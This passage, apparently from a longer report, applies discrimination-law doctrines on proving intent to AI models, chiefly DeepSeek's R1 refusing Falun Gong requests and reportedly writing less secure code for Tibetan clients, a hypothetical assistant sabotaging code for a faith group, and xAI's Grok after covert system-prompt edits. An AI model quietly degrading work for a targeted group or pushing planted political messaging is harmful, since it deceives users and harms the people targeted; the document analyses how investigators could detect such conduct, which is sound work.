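In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a jury may, but does not have to, infer discrimination from the employee's initial showing together with the falsity of the employer's reason. Roger Reeves was 57 when his employer fired him, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had fired him because of his age. The Court upheld the verdict.

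The justices gave two arguments for this inference. People ordinarily treat a lie about an important fact as a sign of guilt. And once the employer's stated reason has failed, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left, especially since the employer is in the best position to know the real reason. Both arguments depend on the accused knowing why it acted, which is much less certain for the developer of a language model than for an employer.

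### R1 under the American test

The initial showing, adapted to R1, would have to establish that a request mentioned a protected group, that R1 could do the task, that it refused or did the task badly, and that it did the same task properly when the request didn't mention the group.

Human plaintiffs often fail because they have nobody to compare themselves with. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against Joe Bravo, whom the Dallas school district had fired after six students complained about racially insensitive remarks. Bravo said the district had discriminated against him because he is Mexican American. Pospis Law's *Fifth Circuit Finds That SCOTUS Ames Decision Did Not Alter Rule* (2026) reports that he lost because he could not name a similarly situated employee from outside his group whom the district had treated better.

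A paired-prompt audit gives an almost perfect comparison. R1's refusals of Falun Gong requests would easily pass this step. Its code for Tibetan clients might not, because the published gap between industrial control software for Tibet and the same kind of software with no place named could easily be due to chance.

DeepSeek would then have to produce a reason. For the refusals, it might point to a rule against helping banned organisations. If that rule named Falun Gong, it would be direct evidence that the company treated the group differently on purpose. A court would then no longer need the three steps, which courts use only when the evidence is circumstantial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026).

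DeepSeek would probably say that it never trained R1 to write insecure code. That denies the accusation without explaining the insecure code, but suppose a judge accepted it after an engineer had testified and the company had searched its data for sabotaged examples. The accuser would then have to show that the denial was false. In a real lawsuit, the accuser could demand internal documents to do this. Without them, the accuser would probably lose, but that would not show that DeepSeek was innocent.

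### A framework that judges criticise

Courts have cited *McDonnell Douglas* more than 57,000 times, but some judges who apply it would like to abandon it. Their complaints became prominent with *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). A heterosexual woman said her employer had passed her over for one gay colleague, then demoted her and given her job to another. Lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that hers was the unusual employer that discriminates against a majority. The Supreme Court unanimously abolished this extra requirement. By the same reasoning, the initial showing against R1 would be no harder to make if it wrote worse code for Han Chinese clients than for Tibetan ones.

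Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but criticized the whole framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that it has no basis in the text of Title VII and still confuses courts after 50 years. The Supreme Court designed it for judges weighing evidence at trial, but courts now use it mostly to decide whether a case should go to trial. Thomas wrote that lower courts were free not to use it.

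The Supreme Court has so far left the framework in place. On January 12, 2026, it refused to hear a case brought by a medical school dean who had lost his position and wanted it to overrule *McDonnell Douglas*. Sheridan and Myers (2026) report in *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* that the Court did not even ask the other side for a response. The refusal sets no precedent, so the justices could still take up the question in another case.

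Appeals courts apply the *McDonnell Douglas* framework differently. Bravo's case shows that the Fifth Circuit still requires a comparable employee after *Ames*. JD Supra's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* reports that the Eleventh Circuit reversed a ruling for an employer because the trial court had treated the framework as a decisive checklist instead of an aid to weighing evidence. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit judges applied the three steps because their own precedents bound them, though two of the three said the framework is wrong. Brandon Holloway lost because he admitted that his evidence of unequal treatment was how he and others felt.

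One of their criticisms applies directly to AI developers. Proving pretext means proving that the employer's stated reason was not its true reason, but Title VII also forbids an employer to let race or religion be one motive among several. A developer could also have mixed motives. The Velt company might need to obey a licensing rule, and its managers might also choose the harshest way of obeying it because they want Velt clients to get bad software. The stated reason would then be true, and an investigator who only looked for a lie would miss the intent.

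### Proof without a motive

Disparate impact is an alternative that doesn't depend on motive. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a security firm that requires new guards to run at a certain speed. If the rule excludes many more women than men, the firm has to justify it, even if nobody wanted to exclude women.

Title VII has three steps for such claims too. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Unlike in *Burdine*, the employer has to persuade the court of this, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less harm and that the employer refuses to adopt.

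At the imaginary coding company, the relevant practice might be the rule of marking every sympathetic answer about the Velt faith as unsafe. An audit of the finished assistant would show that Velt clients get worse code, but not why. To show that the rule is responsible, someone would have to train one copy of the model with the labels and another without them. Under the statute, if a plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The company would then have to defend its training as a whole.

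The company might well persuade a court that it needs the labelling rule, since it could lose its licence without the rule. It would have more trouble explaining why it needs to give Velt clients worse code. The dispute would then be about alternatives, and developers have many. In the previous section's worked example, adding normal help for Velt clients to the training data fixed their code, but the assistant then refused questions about every faith. A plaintiff would want to test whether a real model could learn to refuse only the questions about the Velt. If it could, and the company rejected the change, the company would lose.

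The case also does not fit well under disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices, because the labelling rule names the Velt and the assistant responds to the name itself. A court might instead treat it as intentional discrimination, for which business necessity is no defence under Title VII. The future of disparate impact is also uncertain. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department questioned whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional, and the Supreme Court read a related voting-rights law narrowly in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

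### European rules

British and EU courts require more of the accused. Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 applies when there are facts from which a court could decide, in the absence of any other explanation, that someone broke the Act. The court must then find against that person unless they show that they did not. This shifts the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. In *Igen v Wong* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that an employer in this position must prove that the protected trait played no part at all in its decision. It added that tribunals should normally expect strong evidence, because the employer has the facts.

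The burden shifts only if the accuser first proves facts that suggest discrimination. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in status and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible, and that something more must suggest that one caused the other. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman with computing qualifications had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs at the company. The company's witnesses included none of the people who had rejected him. The Supreme Court ruled that he still had to prove the initial facts, and that the tribunal did not have to draw any conclusion from the missing witnesses.

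An audit can supply that "something more" by showing that the group's name caused the difference. R1's refusals would therefore probably shift the burden to DeepSeek. Saying that it meant no harm would then do little to help the company, because motive is irrelevant to direct discrimination in British law. British law also covers services and religious belief, so it fits R1 better than Title VII does. However, a court might decide that a free download from a foreign company is not a service within the Act.

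EU law shifts the burden of proof furthest when the accused's own methods are obscure. In a 1989 case, the Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not see how the company calculated the supplements. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women in a relatively large group earn less than men on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise women could not enforce their right to equal pay, because no one could tell which supplement was unfair.

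Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer living in Germany, had less information than the Danish union. A company rejected her twice for the same software job without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired anyone else. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to see the successful applicant's file, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts that might shift the burden. The court could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had never interviewed her.

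If a large audit found an unexplained disparity, a developer with a secret training process would, by analogy with *Danfoss*, have to prove that the process did not cause it. By analogy with *Meister*, the secrecy would also be a reason for suspicion. But this second argument is weak for R1, because most leading AI companies keep their training data secret, whether or not their models treat groups differently. Secrecy would be stronger evidence if a company published most of its safety guidelines and withheld only the pages about one group.

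The rules differ most in what happens if nobody ever finds out why the model behaves as it does.

| Rule | What the accuser shows first | What the developer must then do | Who loses if the cause stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McDonnell Douglas* | Worse treatment in circumstances that suggest discrimination | Produce evidence of a legitimate reason | The accuser, if the developer has produced such evidence |
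| Disparate impact under Title VII | A particular practice causes the disparity | Prove that the practice is necessary | The accuser, if nobody can tie the disparity to a practice |
| Section 136 | Facts from which a court could find discrimination | Prove that it did not discriminate | The developer |
| *Danfoss* | A lower average under an opaque system | Prove that the system does not discriminate | The developer |

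When a developer loses under the European rules, the court has decided who should bear the consequences of missing evidence, not whether the developer wanted the disparity. That is a good way to decide who pays for repairs, but it is very weak evidence of what DeepSeek's managers intended.

### When the developer does not know either

Danfoss could have used its files to show how it had calculated each supplement, but a developer might search all of its records and still not know why its model writes worse code for one group. As described in the previous section, machine-learning researchers who read small training datasets could not reliably predict what behaviour each would cause.

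Suppose the Velt company replies to an audit, "We did not train for it." This is true if the bad code is a side effect of its labelling policy, if the model inherited a correlation from web pages, or if activists planted flawed software online. If the auditors believe the reply, they can rule out deliberate targeting by the company. But the reply does not show which of the other three origins is correct, whether the company ignored warnings, or what it will do now.

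The American framework also gives a developer an incentive to guess. A company that admits it doesn't know the cause has produced no reason, and under *Burdine* it could lose. But it may meet its burden if an engineer testifies, without having tested the idea, that the cause was probably a shortage of good code from Velt programmers. A rule suited to developers would treat an honest "we don't know", backed by a serious investigation, as a better answer than a confident but untested theory.

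If the engineer's theory later turns out to be wrong, that is weaker evidence of intent than the false reason in *Reeves*. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of managers who discriminate give a false reason for their decision, but only 10% of innocent managers do. A guilty manager is then eight times as likely as an innocent one to give a false reason. Suppose also that 80% of developers who target a group give a false explanation, but innocent developers guess the cause wrongly half the time. A guilty developer is then only 1.6 times as likely as an innocent one to give a false explanation, which is therefore weak evidence of intent.

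People are not always right about their own motives. Kleinberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The participants denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. An employer who gives a false reason may therefore believe it, so the inference in *Reeves* from a false reason to a discriminatory motive was never fully reliable. But a manager normally knows at least that they made a decision, whereas a developer may first learn of its model's bad code from a newspaper.

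A developer can explain its own decisions more readily than the effects of its training. The company knows, or can find out, whether its guidelines mention the Velt, how its staff labelled answers about them, what it told its contractors, and whether anyone tested the model's code for Velt clients. Outsiders can fairly expect clear answers about these matters, and a false answer is serious evidence of concealment. If the company said that it had no policy on the Velt and leaked labelling guidelines then showed otherwise, *Reeves* would apply with almost full force. Outsiders can reasonably demand only that the company investigate why the model wrote the code it did and report what it finds.

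The same distinction applies to DeepSeek. It would be entirely believable if the company said it had no idea why its model writes worse code for Tibetans, but hard to believe if it said it had no policy affecting Falun Gong, given what the safety standards for its own service say about cults.

### Whether algorithms make proof easier

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that opaque algorithms make disparate impact easier to prove, because the human mind is even more opaque and nobody can rerun a human decision. Many legal scholars think, by contrast, that opaque algorithms make discrimination harder to prove.

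They base this on three properties of algorithms. Algorithms are consistent, because they apply the same criteria to everyone. Even language models, which choose words partly at random, produce stable patterns over many answers. Algorithms are also replicable, so an auditor can change one detail and run the test again. Finally, they are "flat", meaning that a single process produces every result, without the moods, habits and office politics that shape a manager's choice.

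The argument is strongest where plaintiffs must identify a particular practice. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion, with nothing tying them together. In 2025 a federal court gave preliminary permission for a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, and described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy".

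Kim and Eisler also argue that opacity hurts the company that uses the model. The plaintiff needs only inputs and outputs to show a disparity, but the company has to explain why it needs a system that its own engineers can't interpret. Plaintiffs can also propose concrete alternatives, such as retraining the model on more representative data, and measure the difference. Kim and Eisler say few such cases have succeeded because applicants don't know that an algorithm rejected them and can't see how it treated everyone else. They propose letting testers sue after sending in fictitious applications, requiring companies to report results by group, and giving regulators a right to audit.

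R1 supports part of this argument, because anyone can download it and send it thousands of paired prompts, which no one could do with a hiring manager. But the evidence is not necessarily as clear as Kim and Eisler suggest. CrowdStrike collected more than 30,000 answers from R1 yet published too little to establish its main finding, and an attempt to repeat the study found no effect.

Flatness is also more useful for measuring a disparity than for explaining it. A single set of weights can combine the effects of hostile news reports, safety labels and flawed example programs. An auditor can measure the gap without separating these influences, but someone trying to learn whether a person intended it has to separate them. Kim and Eisler's claim concerns disparate impact, and their reforms would mostly provide more information about outputs. R1's outputs are already available, but its training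 records are missing.

Kleinberg and colleagues' optimism depends on those records. They distinguish the "screener", the algorithm that scores job applicants, from the "trainer", the process that produced it. People make the important choices in the trainer, when they decide what outcome to predict, what information to use and which past cases to learn from. An employer could deliberately hire the least productive minority applicants for a few years and then train an algorithm on their records, which would make the whole group look unproductive. Someone who saw only the finished algorithm could not tell its predictions from honest ones. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than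 it is now.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, DeepSeek has released the screener (the model) but withheld much of the trainer (the process that produced it). If DeepSeek had preserved and disclosed everything, outsiders could rerun the training without, for example, the safety labels about Falun Gong, and see whether the refusals or the insecure code disappeared. They could also compare DeepSeek's choices with those of similar companies, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest for employers. If other Chinese developers used similar guidelines and only R1 wrote worse code for Tibetans, the guidelines would be an unlikely cause.

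But their framework covers decisions such as hiring or bail, where an algorithm predicts one measurable outcome from a list of facts. They trace any discrimination in such a system to the human choices behind it, while accepting that a disparity can also reflect real differences between groups. In a language model, those choices involve billions of pages and thousands of labels, and they interact in ways nobody has listed. Preserving the data would therefore let investigators test for a cause, but they might not find one by reading it. Records of the decisions themselves, such as who asked for a set of examples and why, are the most likely to reveal intent.

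Some companies never look for disparities. *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) proposes a doctrine of "discrimination per se" for automated hiring. If the law required employers to audit their systems, a wilful failure to audit and correct them would count as initial evidence of an intent to discriminate. The employer would then have to show that its practice was not discriminatory. Ajunwa stresses that the plaintiff would not automatically win, but would at least have the case heard in court.

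Ajunwa takes the idea from negligence law, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence. In an early Minnesota case, a drugstore clerk sold poison without the label that state law required, and the customer died after taking it. The court held the clerk's employer liable without asking whether a careful person would have labelled the bottle. Ajunwa adds that an employer with its own hiring software is often the only one who could discover its bias. She answers the objection that audits would burden employers by arguing that employers adopt the software to save money and already had to supervise the people it replaces.

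This is a good argument for making the company explain itself, but a weaker one for inferring intent. An unlabelled bottle doesn't show that the clerk wanted to poison the customer. A company that ignores a legal duty to audit is at least careless, and if it suspected what it would find, it may count as knowing about the disparity under the Model Penal Code. But a missing audit does little to distinguish a company that purposely trained its model to write worse code for the Velt from one that never thought about them, because the first company would want to check that the training worked. A hidden audit would be much stronger evidence of purpose, particularly if the company measured the gap repeatedly and it widened with each new version of the model.

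## Inferring purpose from circumstances

A hidden audit that tracks a widening gap between groups is circumstantial evidence of intent, because it is much easier to explain if somebody intended the gap. Investigators will mostly have to rely on such evidence, since people who plan to harm a group seldom say so in writing.

American courts take their standard list of circumstantial evidence of discriminatory purpose from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit company wanted to build subsidised, racially integrated housing in Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb where 27 of 64,000 residents were black. The village refused to rezone the site, which was reserved for single-family homes. Like Helen Feeney two years later, the company had to prove that a discriminatory purpose was one of the reasons for the decision. The Court said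 that evidence of this purpose could include the decision's impact, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from normal practice, and records of what the decision-makers said.

The village won because there was little evidence against it apart from the impact. Minorities made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing. But the village had zoned that part of the village for single-family homes since 1959, when it adopted its first zoning map. Its planning commission followed the usual procedure and even scheduled two extra hearings, and the minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. Oddly, nobody had asked the village's planner for an opinion, but the housing company had not shown that anyone normally did.

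### The same evidence at a developer

An investigator could look for the same kinds of evidence at the imaginary coding company. The company admits that it used safety labels to change how its assistant describes the Velt faith, so the investigator needs evidence about the code.

In judging impact, the kind of flaw matters as well as the number. If Velt clients get programs that are worse in every respect, the assistant may be worse at anything involving the Velt. If their programs run perfectly but lack the checks that keep intruders out, somebody may have chosen those flaws, although training on beginners' code could have the same effect.

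The historical background includes the company's past conduct toward the group. It would be relevant if the company had closed Velt accounts without cause or secretly given Velt users' data to the police. Old misconduct is weaker evidence of intent if the managers responsible have left.

To illustrate the sequence of events, the justices imagined that Arlington Heights had always zoned the site for apartments, then suddenly rezoned it on learning of the integrated housing. That, they wrote, would be "a far different case". Developers save copies of a model during training, so an investigator can test each copy to find when the gap appeared. If it appeared just after the safety labels were added, it was probably a side effect of the labelling policy. A gap that appeared after an official's visit and an unplanned batch of new coding examples would be more suspicious.

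Departures from normal practice can be procedural or substantive. A procedural departure might be a manager buying 3,000 example programs for Velt organisations without involving the data team, and exempting the programs from the usual security scan. As an example of a substantive departure, the justices cited a dispute in Lawton, Oklahoma. The city had refused to rezone a site for low-income housing, although all the surrounding land already had the zoning the builders wanted and two planning directors saw no planning reason to refuse. The equivalent at the coding company might be a reward rule that deducts points for every missing password check, except when the prompt mentions the Velt. The company's licence does not require this exception, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it.

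Internal messages from the time of a decision are usually more reliable than later explanations, because the people writing them had not yet been accused of anything. But they can be ambiguous. Someone who writes "Take the Velt prompts out of the security test" might be hiding the gap, or might think the prompts contain a mistake.

### When numbers are enough

Sometimes the impact is so extreme that a court needs little else to infer purpose. In the 1880s, San Francisco's supervisors refused permits to about 200 Chinese laundry owners and granted them to all but one of about 80 other applicants. The Supreme Court found no explanation except hostility to the Chinese.

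In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court used a statistical calculation to show that chance could not explain a disparity. Rodrigo Partida challenged his conviction in Hidalgo County, Texas, because few Mexican Americans served on the county's grand juries, which decide whether to charge suspects. They made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people whom the county had summoned over 11 years. If the county had chosen people at random, the results would have been close to these:

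expected number = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The standard deviation measures how far a random selection would typically stray from the expected number. The shortfall was 349 people, or about 29 standard deviations. The probability of a departure this large occurring by chance was less than 1 in 10^140.

Texas suggested late in the case that schooling explained the difference. The majority replied that 65% of adults with some schooling were Mexican American, so the result would still be almost impossible by chance. They also refused to assume that Mexican American officials would not discriminate against their own group. The state could have called the commissioners who chose the names, but it called only the judge who had appointed them. The Court ruled against Texas by five votes to four.

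The same calculation would prove much less about a model. Suppose the coding assistant writes flawed programs for 27% of Velt requests and 19% of others. An auditor who tested 250 requests of each kind would typically find a gap of about 2 standard deviations, but testing 46,500 of each would raise it to about 29, as in Hidalgo County.

In Texas, once the court had ruled out chance, human choices were the obvious explanation, because commissioners had picked every name and could usually recognise a Spanish surname. Nobody picks a model's answers one by one, so ruling out chance shows only that the gap has a systematic cause, which could be any of the four origins. Even in Texas, the cause was not necessarily ethnic hostility. A lower court suggested that the commissioners, who came from the higher social classes, had picked people like themselves. The Supreme Court did not decide whether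 that explanation would have made a difference.

Such numbers would be better evidence of purpose if they counted human decisions. If a contractor's staff omitted password checks from 30% of the 2,000 demonstrations they wrote for Velt clients, but from only 2% of those they wrote for everyone else, the comparison with Texas would be much closer.

### Separating the group from the politics

Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong are groups of people, but each is also a political issue for Beijing. Statisticians call two possible causes confounded when they occur together, because a comparison in which both change cannot show which one made the difference.

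American courts face the same problem with voting districts, because Black voters in states such as Louisiana mostly support Democrats. About a third of Louisiana's population is Black, but its legislature drew a map with only one majority-Black district out of six. After a judge held that this probably violated the Voting Rights Act, the state added a second, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them by six votes to three in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). It ruled that the Act had not required the second district, because the Act imposes liability only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination.

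Challengers must separate race from politics, though they do not have to prove intent outright. They normally offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that achieves all of the state's lawful aims equally well, including helping one party. If many such maps would create majority-Black districts and the state cannot explain why it rejected them all, race is the likely reason.

An auditor could separate the two causes for the Velt by testing four kinds of client.

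| Client | Flawed code if the model reacts to the group | Flawed code if it reacts to politics |
|---|---|---|
| A sports club | 19% | 19% |
| An opposition movement | 19% | 27% |
| A Velt sports club | 27% | 19% |
| A Velt opposition movement | 27% | 27% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show an 8-point gap in both cases. To separate the causes for R1, an auditor could include Han Chinese dissidents and an ethnic minority with which Beijing has no prominent dispute, such as the Zhuang.

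The legal comparison fails in one respect. American courts treat helping one party as a permissible reason for drawing an electoral map, but a developer that sabotages its government's opponents is targeting them deliberately, whatever their ethnicity.

In a dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that hardly anyone could meet the majority's test. She imagined a circular district, 90% Black, in the middle of a state where almost everyone else is white. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices, attaches each to a white district, and says it wants six safe Republican seats. No map with a majority-Black district could achieve that, so the challengers would lose. She also quoted a 1982 Senate report warning that officials could leave "a false trail" of records denying any racial motive. Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) adds that legislatures will nearly always want to help a party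 or protect sitting politicians.

The majority pointed out that computers can now draw millions of maps, so people with a good case should be able to find an alternative map. This doesn't apply to language models, where the equivalent is a model retrained to follow the same political rules without writing worse code for the group. Outsiders can't retrain R1 this way without DeepSeek's training data, so a strict version of the *Callais* test would reward a developer for secrecy.

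Kagan's objection applies. If the Velt company could list "being useless to Velt organisations" among its aims, no alternative would meet all of them. A fair test would accept only aims that the company recorded before the dispute and that do not amount to the harm itself.

### Using effects to detect intent

Six weeks after *Callais*, the US Justice Department extended the ruling's reasoning to employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that disparate impact may serve only to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, argues that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits.

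Under this reading, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose. The office infers that the employer probably wanted the harm only if the employer rejects an alternative that is equally effective, no more costly and less harmful to the group. The office draws no such inference if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate.

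Federal agencies customarily follow the office's opinions, and this one answered a request from the commission that enforces Title VII. But courts do not have to follow it, and lawyers and economists cited in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) say it cannot protect employers from lawsuits by private citizens or states.

The main objection comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that created disparate-impact liability. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements excluded many Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because the law covered the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives behind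 them. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the courts found no intent in *Griggs*, but argues that the case involved a serious risk of it. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. The *Arlington Heights* list covers this kind of evidence, and perhaps the lower courts should have given the timing more weight. But the Supreme Court did not base its ruling on any suspicion of intent, so the Office's account of what *Griggs* decided is doubtful.

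The opinion is more convincing about evidence than about liability. Rejecting a harmless alternative does suggest purpose. But AI developers will rarely face such a clear choice, because changing a model's training usually costs money or worsens performance, as it did with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A developer that wants to keep a disparity can therefore usually point to a real drawback to fixing it.

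### What China's rules explain

DeepSeek could plausibly attribute the political part of R1's training to Chinese law. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China to uphold socialist values, and prohibit content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. A company under these rules has a reason to train its model to reject Tibetan independence, whatever its managers think of Tibetans, so such training is weak evidence of hostility to them.

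The measures do not mention insecure code, so they give no such reason for it. They also require providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith and region when designing algorithms, selecting training data and improving models. A company that sabotaged software for Uyghurs would be breaking this rule, so it could not claim that the published regulations required the sabotage. But the ban is weak evidence that no official wanted such sabotage, because officials can give private instructions that contradict a published rule.

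The measures also require providers to write clear and specific rules for the people who label training data, and to check samples of their work. If regulators ask, providers must explain where the data came from and how staff labelled it. DeepSeek should therefore have records of what it told its labellers about Falun Gong. Outsiders are unlikely to learn this from the regulators, who must keep companies' commercial secrets confidential.

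An investigator also has to check which rules applied at the time. China's national safety standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025, so it cannot have been the reason for decisions DeepSeek made before releasing R1 in January that year, though earlier official guidance might have been.

### What xAI said about Grok

Instructions in a system prompt are easier to investigate than training because people can read them. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, twice caused a scandal with posts on the social network X about particular groups. Neither case involved a measured disparity between groups, but both raised the question of what someone at the company had intended.

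On May 14, Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. So xAI accepted that somebody had acted deliberately, but it did not name the person or publish any logs.

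The circumstances suggest a motive but not who acted on it. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had repeatedly claimed that white people there face persecution. Two days before the incident, a first group of white South Africans had arrived in the United States as refugees under a new government programme. An employee who shared Musk's views or wanted to please him could have made the change without being asked, or a superior could have ordered it. In February, a senior xAI engineer had blamed another employee for an unapproved instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company therefore had good reason to know by May that its controls were weak.

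On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI said that an update the night before had accidentally reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. Under these instructions, Grok was not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and was to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. By xAI's account, the antisemitism was a side effect of instructions deliberately written to make Grok blunt and engaging.

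Outsiders could check part of this story because xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident. xAI had recently added a line to the published prompt encouraging Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and removed the line on July 8. The line suggests that the company wanted provocative answers, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted antisemitic ones. After May, however, xAI knew how badly a few sentences in a prompt could affect Grok's posts. If it reactivated the old instructions without testing them, it was careless at best.

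### After the company knows

Once someone has reported a disparity, the developer can no longer say it never thought of it. But carrying on as before doesn't necessarily show that the developer wants the disparity. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar question about a state in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026). A federal court had found that Alabama's voting districts probably weakened Black votes unlawfully, and had ordered a second district where Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2023, but Alabama adopted another map without the second district. The lower court concluded that this was intentional discrimination.

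In June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed Alabama to use its map while the case continued. The majority thought the lower court had wrongly treated a legal disagreement as proof of "discriminatory animus" and should have presumed that the legislature acted in good faith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Alabama had done more than disagree. The lower court had found that the state went out of its way to make it "mathematically impossible" to draw the required district.

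A developer may also disagree with its accusers. When the Washington Post reported CrowdStrike's findings in September 2025, DeepSeek's managers could reasonably have doubted them, because CrowdStrike had not released the full data. Releasing another model without changes would not by itself have shown that they knew R1 wrote worse code for Tibetans. But it would have been careless not to test the claim, and if their own test had confirmed it, they would have been knowingly releasing any later model with the same gap.

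Evidence of purpose would come from conduct that makes sense only if someone wants the gap to remain. For example, the company in the Velt case might repair the same security flaw for every other affected group, or reverse an engineer's successful fix without a technical reason. Delay is weaker evidence, since companies have many known faults and often start with those that affect the most customers. A delay is more suspicious if the company normally repairs severe flaws within a month and the Velt are still waiting after a year.

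Chinese developers should already have a procedure for correcting their models, because the central government's measures require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. If a company retrained its model within days of a political complaint but ignored reports that the model wrote insecure code for Tibetans, that would show the company cared much more about the political problem, but it would not prove that the company wanted the code to be insecure.

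DeepSeek cannot recall the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded, so the best evidence of its attitude after the reports would be whether it warned users and whether it tested its later models for the same gap.

### Missing records and divided companies

Texas lost its case partly because the people who could have explained the jury lists never testified. At a developer, the relevant staff may have left, or nobody may have written down why the company bought a dataset. Missing records can suggest guilt, depending on how they went missing. In American federal courts, judges may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. If the Velt company deletes all staff messages after 90 days, the absence of messages about the Velt proves little. But if it deleted only those messages, in the week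 after an audit appeared, somebody was probably trying to hide what they said.

Even a complete record may show that different people had different purposes. In *Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to spare judges the "fraught enterprise" of deciding whether a whole legislature had a racial motive or only some of its members or the mapmaker it had hired did. In Arlington Heights, some residents who spoke against the housing may have been hostile to minorities, but the courts did not attribute that hostility to the village's officials. Likewise, if a Chinese official is hostile to Uyghurs, an investigator still needs evidence that someone at DeepSeek acted on that hostility.

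Knowledge is easier to attribute to a company than purpose is. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash transactions. The trial judge had told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. By that standard, the Velt company might know that its labelling rule spoils code if one engineer knows that the rule makes the assistant wary of the Velt and another knows that wariness spoils code. But combining the aims of employees who each want something harmless does not give the company a harmful purpose.

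A group decision can have a harmful purpose even if only one member has it. Suppose three directors vote on whether to keep the labelling rule after learning what it does to Velt clients' code. One votes to keep it for the licence, one votes to drop it, and one votes to keep it because he wants the Velt to have bad software. His vote is decisive, so the company has kept the rule partly because of the harm. If the second director had also voted to keep the rule for the licence, the company would have kept it without the hostile vote. In *Arlington Heights*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that once someone proves a partly discriminatory purpose, the decision-maker must show that it would have made the same decision anyway. The company could show this in the second version of the vote.

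The person with the harmful purpose may not have a vote. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to fire someone. At the Velt company, an engineer who wants the gap to remain might falsely tell the directors that nobody can fix it. The directors would then keep the rule in good faith, and an investigator who read only the minutes of their meeting would find no sign of the engineer's purpose.

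## What the inside of a model can show

Every downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 contains the mechanism that makes it refuse requests involving Falun Gong. If R1 really does write worse code for Tibetan clients, every copy contains the mechanism behind that too. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, can look for these mechanisms without DeepSeek's help, and could do so even if the company deleted all its records.

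### Finding a concept and removing it

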